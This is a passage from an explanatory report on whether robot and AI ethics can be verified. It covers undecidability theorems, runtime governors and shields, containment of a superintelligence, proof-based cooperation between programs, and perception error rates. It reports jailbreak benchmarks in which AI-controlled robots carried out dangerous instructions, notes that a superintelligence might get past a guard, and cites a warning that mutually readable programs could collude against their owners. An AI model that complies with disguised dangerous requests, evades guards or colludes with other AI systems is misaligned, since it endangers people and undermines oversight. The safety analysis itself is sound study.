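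Reading the robot's program doesn't prevent the verifier from being wrong. It may find the lines that make the robot misbehave after a "yes", but if it returns "no" because of them, those lines never run, so the robot obeys and the "no" is wrong. An engineer who found those lines would refuse to approve the robot, even if it would technically have obeyed.

### If the robot can't consult the checker

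Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann discuss their assumptions only briefly. The analysis below of what each assumption contributes is this report's own, although philosophers have studied the most important assumption in another setting.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a predictor that must print 0 or 1 before another system chooses 0 or 1. The predictor succeeds if its prediction *P* equals the choice *A*. If the other system sees the prediction and always does the opposite, then *A* = not-*P*, so success would require *P* = not-*P*, which is impossible. More knowledge or computing power doesn't help the predictor, and the other system doesn't need free will, since a simple computer program can reverse its input.

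An outside observer can predict the system's choice if the prediction never reaches the system, but a predictor that must announce its prediction to the system first cannot. If the predictor prints 0, the observer can correctly predict that the system will choose 1.

The same holds in the corridor. Suppose the robots can consult one checker but not a second. If the first answers "yes" when A meets its copy, A will send "clear", and the second can correctly answer "no".

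Even a simple algorithm can check robots that consult no checker. It runs the part of A's program that chooses the message, using the recorded data about B, and compares the result with the rule. Every planning step ends, so the algorithm always finishes for these robots. It fails only when A's program calls that same algorithm, because running A's program would then require the algorithm to run itself on the same question, endlessly.

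The claim that no checker can exist, "algorithmic or otherwise", is therefore false if the robots have no access to the checker. An ordinary algorithm can predict what A will send next. The halting-problem theorems still show that no algorithm can determine, for every robot with unlimited memory, whether it will obey the rule forever, but a non-algorithmic oracle that could do so would no longer lead to a contradiction.

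Cutting the radio link to the checker may not stop a robot from consulting it, because the robot could carry its own copy. Similarly, Rummens and Cuypers discuss a version of the paradox by the philosopher Michael Scriven in which nobody reveals the prediction. The predicted system has the same information and abilities as the predictor, so it calculates the prediction itself.

A robot can defeat a checker only if it has enough time to consult it. Suppose each planning step may use at most a million instructions, after which the robot sends "wait" by default. A checker on a faster computer can follow any such step to its end. If the robot tries to run the same check inside its own planning step, it uses up its million instructions and sends "wait", as the outside checker correctly predicts. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on whether human choices are predictable,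 makes the related point that predicting an agent may take as much computing power as the agent uses.

The essay also describes how to make a prediction without giving the agent a chance to defy it. The predictor can seal the prediction in an envelope, or encrypt it and withhold the key until after the event. A checker could record its verdicts on A in the same way, and anyone could later confirm that they were right.

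These points narrow what the theorem establishes, without showing that it is false. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "unverifiability of robot ethics" as proven and describes it as an extension of Rice's theorem. That description fits the halting-problem theorem about single robots better than the one about messages. The paper's table notes special assumptions, such as perfect information or infinite speed, for several other results but none for this one. It could fairly add the assumption that robots can consult the checker.

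### Other ways to avoid the contradiction

The proof also depends on when the checker answers. The checker has to predict the message from A's program while A can still change the message. If A instead commits to a message before the checker examines it, A can't react to the verdict, and the checker only has to determine whether the message is "clear" and whether a person is in the corridor. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann nevertheless conclude that observers can't rely on an ethical governor, a component that can check an action after the robot has committed to it.

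Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to restrict the programs. The theorem applies only if program A is among the robots that the checker must judge. If the warehouse admits only programs that send "wait" whenever a person is in the corridor, a checker that always answers "yes" is right about all of them in this situation, though it would be wrong about many robots that the warehouse doesn't admit.

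Such a restriction wouldn't have to ban all consultation, because the problem comes from robots that consult the checker and then defy it. Rummens and Cuypers contrast the defiant system with a "fatalist" one that always acts as predicted. A fatalist robot would send "wait" after a "yes" and "clear" after a "no", so either answer would be correct. But a correct answer wouldn't necessarily protect the person in the corridor, since the robot would still send "clear" after a "no".

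The theorem covers only deterministic checkers, but random answers don't help much. If a checker answers "yes" about each of the two copies of A with probability *p*, independently each time, an observer gets the right answer when it differs from the one A received, because A does the opposite of what it is told. This happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half, so the best such checker does no better on this question than a coin toss.

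A checker that can decline to answer does better. It could return "yes" only when it has a proof that the message obeys the rule, and "not proven" otherwise. If A treats "not proven" like a "no", it sends "wait", but the checker has made no mistake because "not proven" is not a prediction of what A will do. This checker doesn't meet the definition, which requires a "yes" or "no", but it might be enough for an engineer deciding whether to install a robot.

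### Which observer decides what is ethical?

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann define the checker relative to an observer, so its answers represent what that observer considers ethical. Two observers can have different checkers that disagree about the same message, so the theorem doesn't assume a single correct ethical code.

Whether a property is non-trivial depends on the observer too. If an observer's code concerns only damage to robots, both "wait" and "clear" are permissible when a person is in the corridor, so a checker that always answers "yes" is correct. For an observer who cares about the person, no checker can always be right in this situation, as long as the theorem's other assumptions hold.

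Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann illustrate this with the trolley problem. If an observer thinks that turning left is ethical and turning right isn't, and judges advice to another robot by the same standard, then the messages "go left" and "go right" make the property non-trivial. The observer can't treat both options as equally good or be unsure. The theorem therefore covers observers with definite views on hard cases, whether or not anyone else shares those views.

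They conclude that ethical laws for robots "must not allow for the existence of meaningful alternative opinions". Their examples of well-designed rules are the rules of chess and a rule for the trolley problem that always puts the passengers' survival first. But this advice doesn't follow from their definition, which concerns alternative messages rather than opinions. The rules of chess leave no room for opinion, yet they allow some moves and forbid others. A robot that could advise another to make either a legal or an illegal move would be in the same position as A with "wait" and "clear". The theorem also applies to the corridor rule, which is just as clear as the rules of chess.

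The advice makes more sense if an illegal move doesn't count as a "meaningful" instruction, for instance because the robots can't send it. But then the property is trivial because the robots' choice of messages is limited, whether or not observers agree about ethics.

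## Whether these theorems defeat a well-designed robot

Theorems about all robots matter little to an engineer who can choose which robot to build. A warehouse owner only needs to know about the robots in the warehouse, and can reject any design that nobody has proved safe. Engineers have been proving properties of particular designs for years. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) identifies 63 relevant papers from 2007 to 2018. One covers control algorithms for surgical robots, and another covers three robots that carry an object together.

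The theorems would still be a problem for this engineer if they ruled out the tools for making a robot safe, or if every useful robot were too complicated for those tools. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen claim that their results rule out one such tool, the ethical governor.

### Blocking an action instead of predicting it

In the conclusion of their 2022 paper, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen write that their theorems rule out any general method of verifying ethical or legal behaviour. They give the example of ethical governors, which check a robot's proposed actions while it is running, but offer no separate proof for them.

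The claim doesn't follow from either theorem in the paper. One theorem concerns an algorithm that reads a robot's program and decides whether the robot will always obey a rule. The other concerns a verifier that makes the same decision after testing the robot for a while. A governor compares one action that the planner has already computed with the rule, and makes no decision about the robot's future behavior.

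The corridor governor replaces "clear" with "wait" whenever the sensor reports a person. With this governor added, a robot running any program Q in the model never sends "clear" while the sensor reports a person. This holds even if Q contains a hidden computation and nobody can predict whether it will stop. A robot also cannot get around the governor by consulting a checker and doing the opposite, because the governor acts last.

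The model itself includes a simple governor. If a program jams or exceeds the fixed number of instructions for a cycle, the robot outputs "nil" and goes on to the next cycle, so nobody has to predict which programs will overrun.

Their claim is more plausible when the governor must enforce a harder rule, such as that A must never send a message that will ever lead B to break the code. A's governor would then have to predict what B will do, and the theorems do limit how well it could do that.

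### Which rules a governor can enforce

Computer security researchers had faced the same question about ordinary software. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and many parts of operating systems work this way. He proved that such a mechanism can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

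1. Whether a run obeys the rule depends on that run alone, and not on what the program might have done in other runs.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a breach.
3. Every breach occurs after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Schneider represents them with small machines he calls security automata. For the rule "send no messages after reading a file", the automaton has one state for before the program has read a file and one for after. The second state has no permitted step for sending a message. A governor could use the same design to stop a hospital robot from contacting other robots once it has opened a patient's record.

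Duties to act are harder to enforce. Schneider considers a seller who has to provide a service after a customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything else first, but the program may then do nothing. The monitor can never establish that the program won't eventually provide the service. For the same reason, a monitor cannot enforce the duty to deliver a medicine at least once.

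Adding a deadline helps only if the governor can stop the count toward it. If a program must act within a certain number of its own steps, the governor can halt it before it reaches the limit. Halting doesn't help if the deadline is in seconds, because time continues to pass.

| Rule for a robot | Can a governor enforce it by stopping the robot? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never send "clear" while the sensor reports a person | Yes | Each breach is a single message |
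| Contact no other robot after opening a patient's record | Yes | The governor has to remember only one fact |
| Report your position within 100 of your own steps | Yes | A stopped robot takes no more steps |
| Report your position within ten seconds | No | Time passes while the robot is stopped |
| Deliver the medicine at least once | No | The robot could always still do it later |
| Let no message reveal which patients are ill | No | It depends on what the robot would have sent in other runs |

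Stopping a robot so that it never owes another report satisfies the wording of the rule but helps nobody. A governor that can add actions as well as block them is more useful. It could keep its own clock and send the position after nine seconds. But to deliver the medicine itself, it would need its own navigation program, which engineers would then have to verify.

An algorithm must also be able to apply the rule to each action, a requirement Schneider builds into his automata. The corridor rule meets it, because the governor only compares a message with a sensor reading. But suppose A can send B new software, and the ethical code forbids A to send any software that would ever make B break the code. The breach happens at a definite moment, but no governor can recognise every case, because it would have to decide what arbitrary software will do.

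B can get around this difficulty, as the railway could have with its switch, by accepting only software that comes with a proof. Schneider describes this technique, called proof-carrying code.

The governor can enforce even a suitable rule only if it monitors every relevant action. Schneider warns that a program may contain many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that designers have to identify them all. They also have to keep the program from accessing the governor's memory, or the program could disable the governor.

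Several of Schneider's monitors can run together without conflict because stopping the program satisfies all of them, but governors that replace actions can conflict. For example, one might replace "clear" with "wait" to protect a person, while another forbids "wait" because B has been blocking a fire exit for too long.

### Intervening early enough

A governor also has to act while the robot can still avoid the breach. This is easy when the robot is about to send a radio message, but not when it is a heavy machine in motion.

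Suppose a robot is moving along a row of squares towards another robot that has parked across a doorway. At each step, it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and then it moves that many squares. It is moving at three squares per step and has four free squares ahead.

| New speed | Free squares left after the move | Shortest possible next move |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
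| 2 | 2 | 1 |

None of these choices causes an immediate collision, so a governor that checks only one step ahead would allow them all. But unless the robot slows down now, it will hit the parked robot on its next move.

A shield is a governor that avoids this mistake by computing in advance which states are still recoverable. The computation begins with every state that doesn't itself break the rule. It then removes any state in which every available action could lead outside the set, depending on what the surroundings do. It repeats this until no such states remain, which must happen if the number of states is finite. While the robot is running, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the robot inside the remaining set. If the robot starts inside the set, it always has at least one such action.

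In the example, a robot at speed *v* needs at least *v*(*v* − 1)/2 free squares. At speed 3, the robot therefore needs three squares, and it has four. If it keeps its speed, it will still need three but have only one left, so the shield makes it slow down.

Shields suit learned controllers because the proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. The safe-distance rule for cars works similarly, since it requires braking while a gap remains. But the proof does depend on a model of the surroundings. If the parked robot can reverse towards the moving one, the formula above allows too small a gap.

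### Robots that are easier to check

Designers can also restrict the whole program so that it can be verified. For example, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen themselves note that an algorithm can decide whether a robot obeys a rule if finite-state automata can describe both the robot's possible behaviour and the behaviour the rule allows. They end their paper by calling for correctness by construction in all modern AI systems. So although they reject ethical governors, they largely agree with the governors' designers about what engineers should build.

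Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose another restriction, that an AI system must always reach a final state. They start with a neural network that always finishes its computation because it has a fixed number of layers. If its input has *L* bits, it has 2 to the power of *L* possible inputs, and one could in principle check the output for each.

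Since this would usually take far too long, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. A "judge" function examines each output, and the system replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This is essentially an ethical governor, and it works with any model that is sure to finish running. They expect defining the judge to be the main difficulty.

An autonomous system, however, runs its model repeatedly. In their 2024 preprint, Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may finish every pass while the agent built around it never stops. They therefore want a counter, or something equivalent, that forces the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They also state that halting only makes it decidable whether a system is aligned with human values and does not make the system aligned.

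Safety can be undecidable even for software that always halts. The villainess's railway software always finishes quickly, but no algorithm can decide for all such software whether it is safe, because it accepts signal sequences of any length. Safety becomes decidable when both the number of steps and the length of the input have a fixed limit.

Exhaustive checking is practical only if that limit is very low. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable amount of time. A robot that receives one eight-bit sensor reading per cycle has that many possible input sequences after ten cycles, perhaps one second of work. A computer checking a billion billion sequences per second would need two weeks to cover them.

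Halting is also an awkward requirement for robots with continuing duties. An idle robot won't send a false "clear", but it won't report its position either.

### Containing a superintelligence

A well-known argument about AI safety has the same weakness as the claim about governors. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They assume that it contains a program that can run every other program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that strict containment would require simulating this program, which is infeasible in theory and in practice.

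Removing a program's radio stops it from sending messages, without anyone having to simulate the program. Simulation becomes necessary only if a guard must allow every harmless action and block every harmful one. The rule "Do not harm humans" covers all the consequences of an action, so if the superintelligence tried to release a piece of software, the guard would have to predict what that software would do.

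The guard could instead require a proof of safety, and the computability argument gives no reason to think it would then let harmful software through. This strictness has almost no drawback for a warehouse robot with two possible messages. The drawback would be far greater for a superintelligence, because people would presumably build one to get results they could not produce or easily check themselves. A superintelligence might also find a way past the guard that the designers had not considered. That danger is serious, but it doesn't follow from the halting problem.

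*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. If so, restricting the whole program may make it less capable. A governor avoids this problem because it leaves the planner unrestricted.

### Programs that prove things about each other

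The theorem about robots that consult a checker relies on a program that queries the checker about its own copy and then acts contrary to the answer. A program can instead follow the answer, which can lead to cooperation.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies two programs that read each other's source code and then each choose to cooperate or defect. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two delivery robots at a narrow gate face this dilemma if each gains by pushing ahead and both lose time when neither gives way.

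A simple program can solve the problem by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but it would defect against a copy that had one extra comment in its code. Barasz and colleagues examine a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

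When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the apparent deadlock. It states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" for some statement *S*, then it also proves *S*. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let *S* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If *S* is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates. Both will then cooperate, so *S* will be true.
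3. Peano arithmetic can reproduce the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves *S*.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and neither needs a list of trusted programs in advance.

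FairBot cannot check every program. Barasz and colleagues point out that it is easy to write pairs of programs for which none of their formal systems can prove whether one will cooperate with the other. FairBot defects when it finds no proof of cooperation, so it may lose the benefit of working with a program that would have cooperated. A warehouse that admits only robots with proofs may likewise turn away robots that would have behaved acceptably.

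The original FairBot could search for a proof forever. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies versions that check only proofs up to a certain length. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. According to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, how high it must be is an open problem, so it is unclear whether two robots could find the proof in the few seconds they have at a gate.

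Some progress has been made towards practical use. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this kind of reasoning in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and that their software automatically writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. He also describes an alternative in which each program simulates the other and bases its choice on the result. Each program occasionally acts without simulating, so that the simulations don't go on forever. If it does this one time in ten, the chain of simulations is ten programs long on average.

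Proven cooperation isn't necessarily good for people. Levine warns that programs that can read each other might collude against their owners in ways humans can't detect. The FairBot proof would still hold if "cooperate" meant helping another robot hide an accident.

### Robots that run on learned models

Programmers wrote the decision rules in most of the robots discussed so far, but many newer robots rely on learned models. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* describes a system from July 2026 that combines a model for understanding the scene with two models that control the body and hands. Each layer has its own guardrails. Its makers could limit how long these models run, which would satisfy the halting requirement. But the robot isn't correct by construction, because its developers trained it on examples.

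Developers also guide such robots with principles in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls a list of these principles a robot constitution. In its method, AI models generate rules to counter undesirable situations, rather than starting from a few abstract laws like Asimov's. An automatic procedure then amends the rules, which tends to make them more general. A constitution can cover situations that are hard to express in logic, but the robot's model has to interpret it, and there is no proof that the robot's behavior will conform to it.

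The evidence for these robots therefore comes from tests. The same paper introduced ASIMOV, a set of safety questions for robots. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presented a second version, which tests whether models can identify dangers such as lifting a box that may be too heavy or handing hot coffee to a child. A third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, followed in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it tests whether a robot's reasoning model will refuse an unsafe command from its action model. This resembles one robot refusing another's instruction, although both models belong to the same robot.

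The most recent benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out in November 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2.5. It tests whether disguised requests can make a robot do something dangerous. Published results differ. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5 per cent of the attempts, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8 and 73.5 per cent for 1,500 prompts. Both sets of figures come from Google, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified them.

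Either result would be a large improvement, but neither is a guarantee. With 1,500 prompts, a rate of 99.5 per cent leaves seven or eight successful attacks, and 98.8 per cent leaves 18. An attacker who finds one of them can reuse it.

Results were much worse in RoboHarm, a test described in Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. The test gave three AI systems control of the same pair of robotic arms and included five dangerous tasks, which each system was asked to carry out 20 times each.

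| System | Refusals on safety grounds | Dangerous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

All of Claude's refusals came from one task, stabbing a baby doll. Claude heated a can of compressed air in 16 of 20 attempts. MolmoAct2 did the least damage, but it cannot refuse in words, so its low score probably reflects lack of skill more than caution. The test used only one wording for each instruction, so other wordings might produce different results.

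A shield around the learned model could turn some of these rates into guarantees. It could limit the speed of the arms whenever a sensor detects a person nearby, whatever the model outputs. A shield against mixing bleach with ammonia would be much harder to design, because it would have to recognise the bottles. That would probably take another learned model, and the guarantee would hold only when that model was right. Google DeepMind's robots already try to stop when people come close, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates Gemini Robotics 2, cautions that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

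### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs for AI systems far more capable than these robots. Melo and colleagues cite Tegmark and Omohundro, who regard provably safe systems as the only viable path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a proof would need:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
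- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The case for formal verification is strongest where a single failure would be catastrophic, since no number of successful tests can rule out a failure. The impossibility theorems don't refute this case, because developers can discard any system for which the verifier finds no proof that it meets the ethical constraints.

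Dickson (2024) raises a different objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, so a guarantee is only as reliable as the model it is based on. He doubts that anyone can model the most worrying threats in enough detail, or measure the world accurately enough to apply such a model. Restricting the AI system's program does not address these objections.

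How damaging these theorems are depends on what the proof is meant to show. To prove the corridor rule, engineers need little more than a model of A's program, but a proof that no robot ever injures anyone would also need a model of how people move. Luckcuck and colleagues considered detailed models of human behaviour to be beyond the formal methods of 2019.

Finding proofs has become easier since Dalrymple and Dickson wrote. Levine describes AI systems that take part in mathematical research and often produce proofs a computer can check. But he also gives the example of a tool that correctly proves a weaker statement than its user intended. Better proof-finding won't correct that kind of mistake or make a sensor detect a person it has missed.

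## What a robot must sense correctly

If the corridor governor's sensor misses a person, the governor lets "clear" through, and robot B may hit that person even though every verified component worked as proved. The consequence-engine proofs have the same weakness because they assume the simulator's predictions are correct.

### Proved decisions, assumed perception

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, explain why engineers apply formal proof to only part of an autonomous system. They divide the system into three layers. The top layer is a program called the agent, which makes the main choices, such as where to go next. The middle layer is a control system, such as an autopilot, which carries out those choices. The bottom layer is the sensors, motors and other hardware. They recommend formal verification for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation for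 the control system, and real-world tests for the hardware.

This split makes the proof feasible because the agent mostly receives yes-or-no reports, such as whether a threshold has been reached, rather than exact sensor values. A model checker can go through every combination of those reports, but not every image that a camera might take of a corridor.

The agent stores these reports as "beliefs", which in this field means entries in a program's record of the world, true or false. What Fisher, Dennis and Webster claim to verify is that the agent always tries to meet its requirements, given its beliefs, and "never deliberately chooses options it believes will lead to bad situations". Their formula amounts to this:

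    if B(achieving g leads to something bad), then not I(g)

Here B means that the agent believes something, and I(g) means that it intends to achieve g. They state that such guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its overall effects.

They settle for this for two reasons. Nobody can build a perfect model of the real world, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. They also think we judge people in much the same way, and consider someone to have behaved safely if they took all the available information into account and competently picked the safest option, even if it ended badly. The person in the corridor is injured just as badly whether the harm was accidental or deliberate, though the distinction may well matter to an accident investigator.

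Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the example of a rule that when two aircraft approach each other head-on, each must turn right. This is a robot-to-robot interaction if both aircraft are unmanned. They report a proof that whenever an aircraft's agent believes something is approaching head-on, it also believes that the aircraft is heading right. That statement is only about the agent's beliefs, so an aircraft whose sensor never reports anything would satisfy it even while flying straight at another aircraft.

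Engineers need extra assumptions to draw conclusions about the world from a robot's beliefs. In another example, a robot searches for survivors after an earthquake. The proof shows that if the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. It could be wrong if a survivor is lying under rubble. If engineers assume that its sensors detect humans accurately and its motors work, they can conclude that either the robot finds the human or the area really is empty.

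Adding a second robot to lift the rubble requires more assumptions. The proof about the lifter begins when it receives the searcher's message, so the two robots need a reliable radio link to succeed together. The proof also assumes that once the lifter sets out to free somebody, it will eventually believe that the rubble is clear. Even with these assumptions, the proof shows only that the lifter will come to believe that the human is free.

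### What robot A has to get right

In the warehouse, A must sense more than whether a person is in the corridor. The table lists four things A can get wrong, whether each error breaks the corridor rule, and how each could lead B to hit someone.

| What A must know | Example of an error | Does A break its rule? | How B could hit someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person is there | The sensor misses someone | Yes, if A sends "clear" | B enters an occupied corridor |
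| Where B is | B is waiting at a different corridor | No | B applies "clear" to the wrong corridor |
| What B intends | A expects B to cross at once, but B finishes loading first | No | Someone walks in before B sets off |
| Whether a message arrived | A sends "clear" and then "wait", but B receives only "clear" | No | B enters after A has tried to stop it |

Missing a person is the only error that makes A break its rule, because the rule doesn't cover B. The other errors don't affect A's guarantee, but they undermine the larger claim that B hits nobody.

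Falsely detecting a person is less dangerous than missing one, because A sends "wait" and B only loses some time. Designers can therefore make the sensor report a person on weak evidence so that it misses fewer people, though this causes more delays. If B stays put until it hears "clear", losing a "clear" message only delays it and losing a "wait" does no harm. If B treats silence as permission to move, losing a "wait" can kill someone.

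That leaves the case in the table, where B has an old "clear" and never receives the "wait" that cancels it. One remedy is to make every "clear" expire after, say, two seconds. This removes the need for a perfect radio link, but B now needs an accurate clock, and the corridor still has to stay empty until B has crossed.

No sensor measures B's intention. A can guess it from B's movements, or B can announce it, but then A has to rely on the announcement being true and coming from B.

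### How small error rates add up

Imagine that A's decision layer never errs and that its sensor misses a person only once in every 10,000 encounters in which somebody is in the corridor. The warehouse has 1,000 such encounters a day, and the misses are independent of each other. Then:

    chance of a day with no miss     = (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905
    chance of a day with a miss      = 1 − 0.905            ≈ 0.095

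The sensor is right 99.99 per cent of the time, yet on any given day there is about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one failure. Over 30 days the chance is 95 per cent. In each failure, A sends a "clear" that its code forbids, though the person may step aside and avoid injury. Improving the decision layer can't help, because it is already perfect. To bring the daily chance down to one in 1,000, the engineers would need a sensor that misses only about one person in a million.

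The assumption that misses are independent is doubtful for a fleet of identical robots. They run the same software on the same model of camera, so low sun through a skylight could blind all of them at once. The next table keeps the average at one miss every ten days and varies only how the misses cluster.

| Pattern of misses | Chance of at least one miss on a given day | Misses on a day that has any | Chance of 30 days without a miss |
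|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.5% | Usually 1 | 5% |
| One day in 100 is bad, with 1 miss per 100 encounters | 1% | About 10 | 74% |
| Every encounter fails on one day in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 99.7% |

When errors are correlated, failures occur on fewer days, but those days are far worse. A clean record is also weaker evidence that the sensor is reliable. Someone will probably notice a sensor this poor within a month if its misses are independent, but if they all come on one day, the warehouse could run for years before anyone found out.

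Correlated errors also make back-ups less effective. Suppose B also has a camera and stops if it sees someone. If each camera independently misses one person in 10,000, both miss the same person once in 100 million encounters, and the daily chance of a failure drops to 0.001 per cent. If B misses the same people as A, its camera adds nothing and the chance stays at 9.5 per cent. Even if B shares only one in a hundred of A's misses, the daily chance is about 0.1 per cent, a hundred times higher than with independent cameras. Identical robots are therefore poor at catching each other's mistakes, although it is easier to bring them under a common set of traffic rules.

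Some evidence suggests that perception errors cluster. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,000 simulated runs of a small racing car that steers by laser scans. Most of the error occurred near a corner of the track. Each run had only one car, so the data don't measure correlation across a fleet, but identical cars would presumably have trouble at the same corner.

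### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

One response is to keep the assumptions but detect when they fail. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, using a cruise control program. The program receives four yes-or-no reports: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Without assumptions, the model checker must consider all 16 combinations each time the program reads its sensors.

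The team assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and accelerate only when it is safe. This reduced the number of states from 4,906 to 1,677 and the checking time from about 31 minutes to 8. But a real driver may break these assumptions, and then the proof no longer applies.

Their method uses one written description of the assumptions twice:

1. Software turns the description into the model of the surroundings that the model checker uses for the proof.
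2. It also turns the description into a monitor, which follows the robot's incoming reports and its actions while it runs.
3. If the monitor sees an event that the description doesn't allow, it raises an error. The system is now outside the conditions of the proof, and control should pass to a human or a failsafe system, or the program should reassess whether it is still safe.

To test this, Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that it could no longer override the driver. The new program passed verification only under the assumption that drivers accelerate when it is safe. In the simulator, a driver who broke that assumption could cause a crash. The monitor correctly logged the violation, but only at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, which leaves a human very little time to take over. In the corridor, A could follow a mistaken "clear" with a "wait", which helps only if B hasn't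 gone in yet.

A fuller version of the work, *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), adds a simulated Mars rover. The model checker ran out of memory without the assumptions and finished in 51 seconds with them. The monitor took about 0.7 milliseconds per event on average, which is fast enough for most robots. The team then made the rover's camera mast fail to open. The program ordered the mast to open but never received a report that it had. The monitor raised an error when the program went on to its next command, which was to turn the wheels.

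The rover also shows that such a monitor can't detect a false report that fits the description, because it checks reports and commands, not the mast itself. If a faulty switch had reported that the mast was open, the events would have looked normal and the monitor would not have raised an alarm.

In the corridor, a monitor could detect an error if a person in the middle disappeared between two readings, since people leave by the ends. It could not detect that the sensor had missed a person entirely, because "empty" is an ordinary reading, and this is the error that makes A break its rule. The monitor also checks only written assumptions, and Ferrando and colleagues leave noisy and uncertain beliefs to future work. They add that a violation isn't always dangerous. A driver who presses both pedals may not crash, so a robot that hands over control at every violation may do so more often than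 necessary.

A second source of information can expose some of the errors that a single robot's monitor misses. If A reports an empty corridor and B reports a person in it, at least one of them is wrong, and A should send "wait". This comparison can't reveal errors that both robots make.

### Statistical guarantees for perception

Nobody can prove that a camera is always right, so some researchers measure its errors and prove a bound on future ones, usually with conformal prediction. Suppose engineers drive a robot 99 times and record its largest perception error in each run. If the next run is of the same kind, its largest error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 runs. There is therefore at least a 95 per cent chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. The engineers then design the controller to be safe for any error up to that size.

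The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, which means that their order doesn't affect how probable any set of results is. It doesn't depend on how the camera or its neural network works, but switching to a new camera after calibration, or calibrating in summer and then operating in winter light, can break this assumption.

*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) applies the method to one robot following another. In the simulation, the follower has to keep the leader within its camera's view and between 0.3 and 3 metres away. The camera is least accurate when the leader is near the edge of the picture, where an error is also most likely to make the follower lose sight of it. Suganda and Hu therefore divided the follower's possible positions into three zones by risk, and used 450 calibration runs to set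 a separate error margin for each. They allowed the error to exceed the margin in 1 per cent of runs in the riskiest zone, 10 per cent in the middle zone and 45 per cent in the safest.

| Method | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No allowance for perception error | 4 |
| One small margin everywhere | 23 |
| One large margin everywhere | 73 |
| A separate margin for each zone | 95 |

The large margin failed so often because it was too cautious. It frequently left the controller with no action that met all the constraints.

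The theorem guarantees success in only 44 per cent of runs, well below the 95 per cent seen in testing, because the three chances of exceeding a margin add up to 56 per cent in the worst case. Suganda and Hu explain that the bound treats every large error as a failure, although an error is usually harmless when the leader is in the middle of the picture. That explanation is convincing, but it leaves the higher figure unproved.

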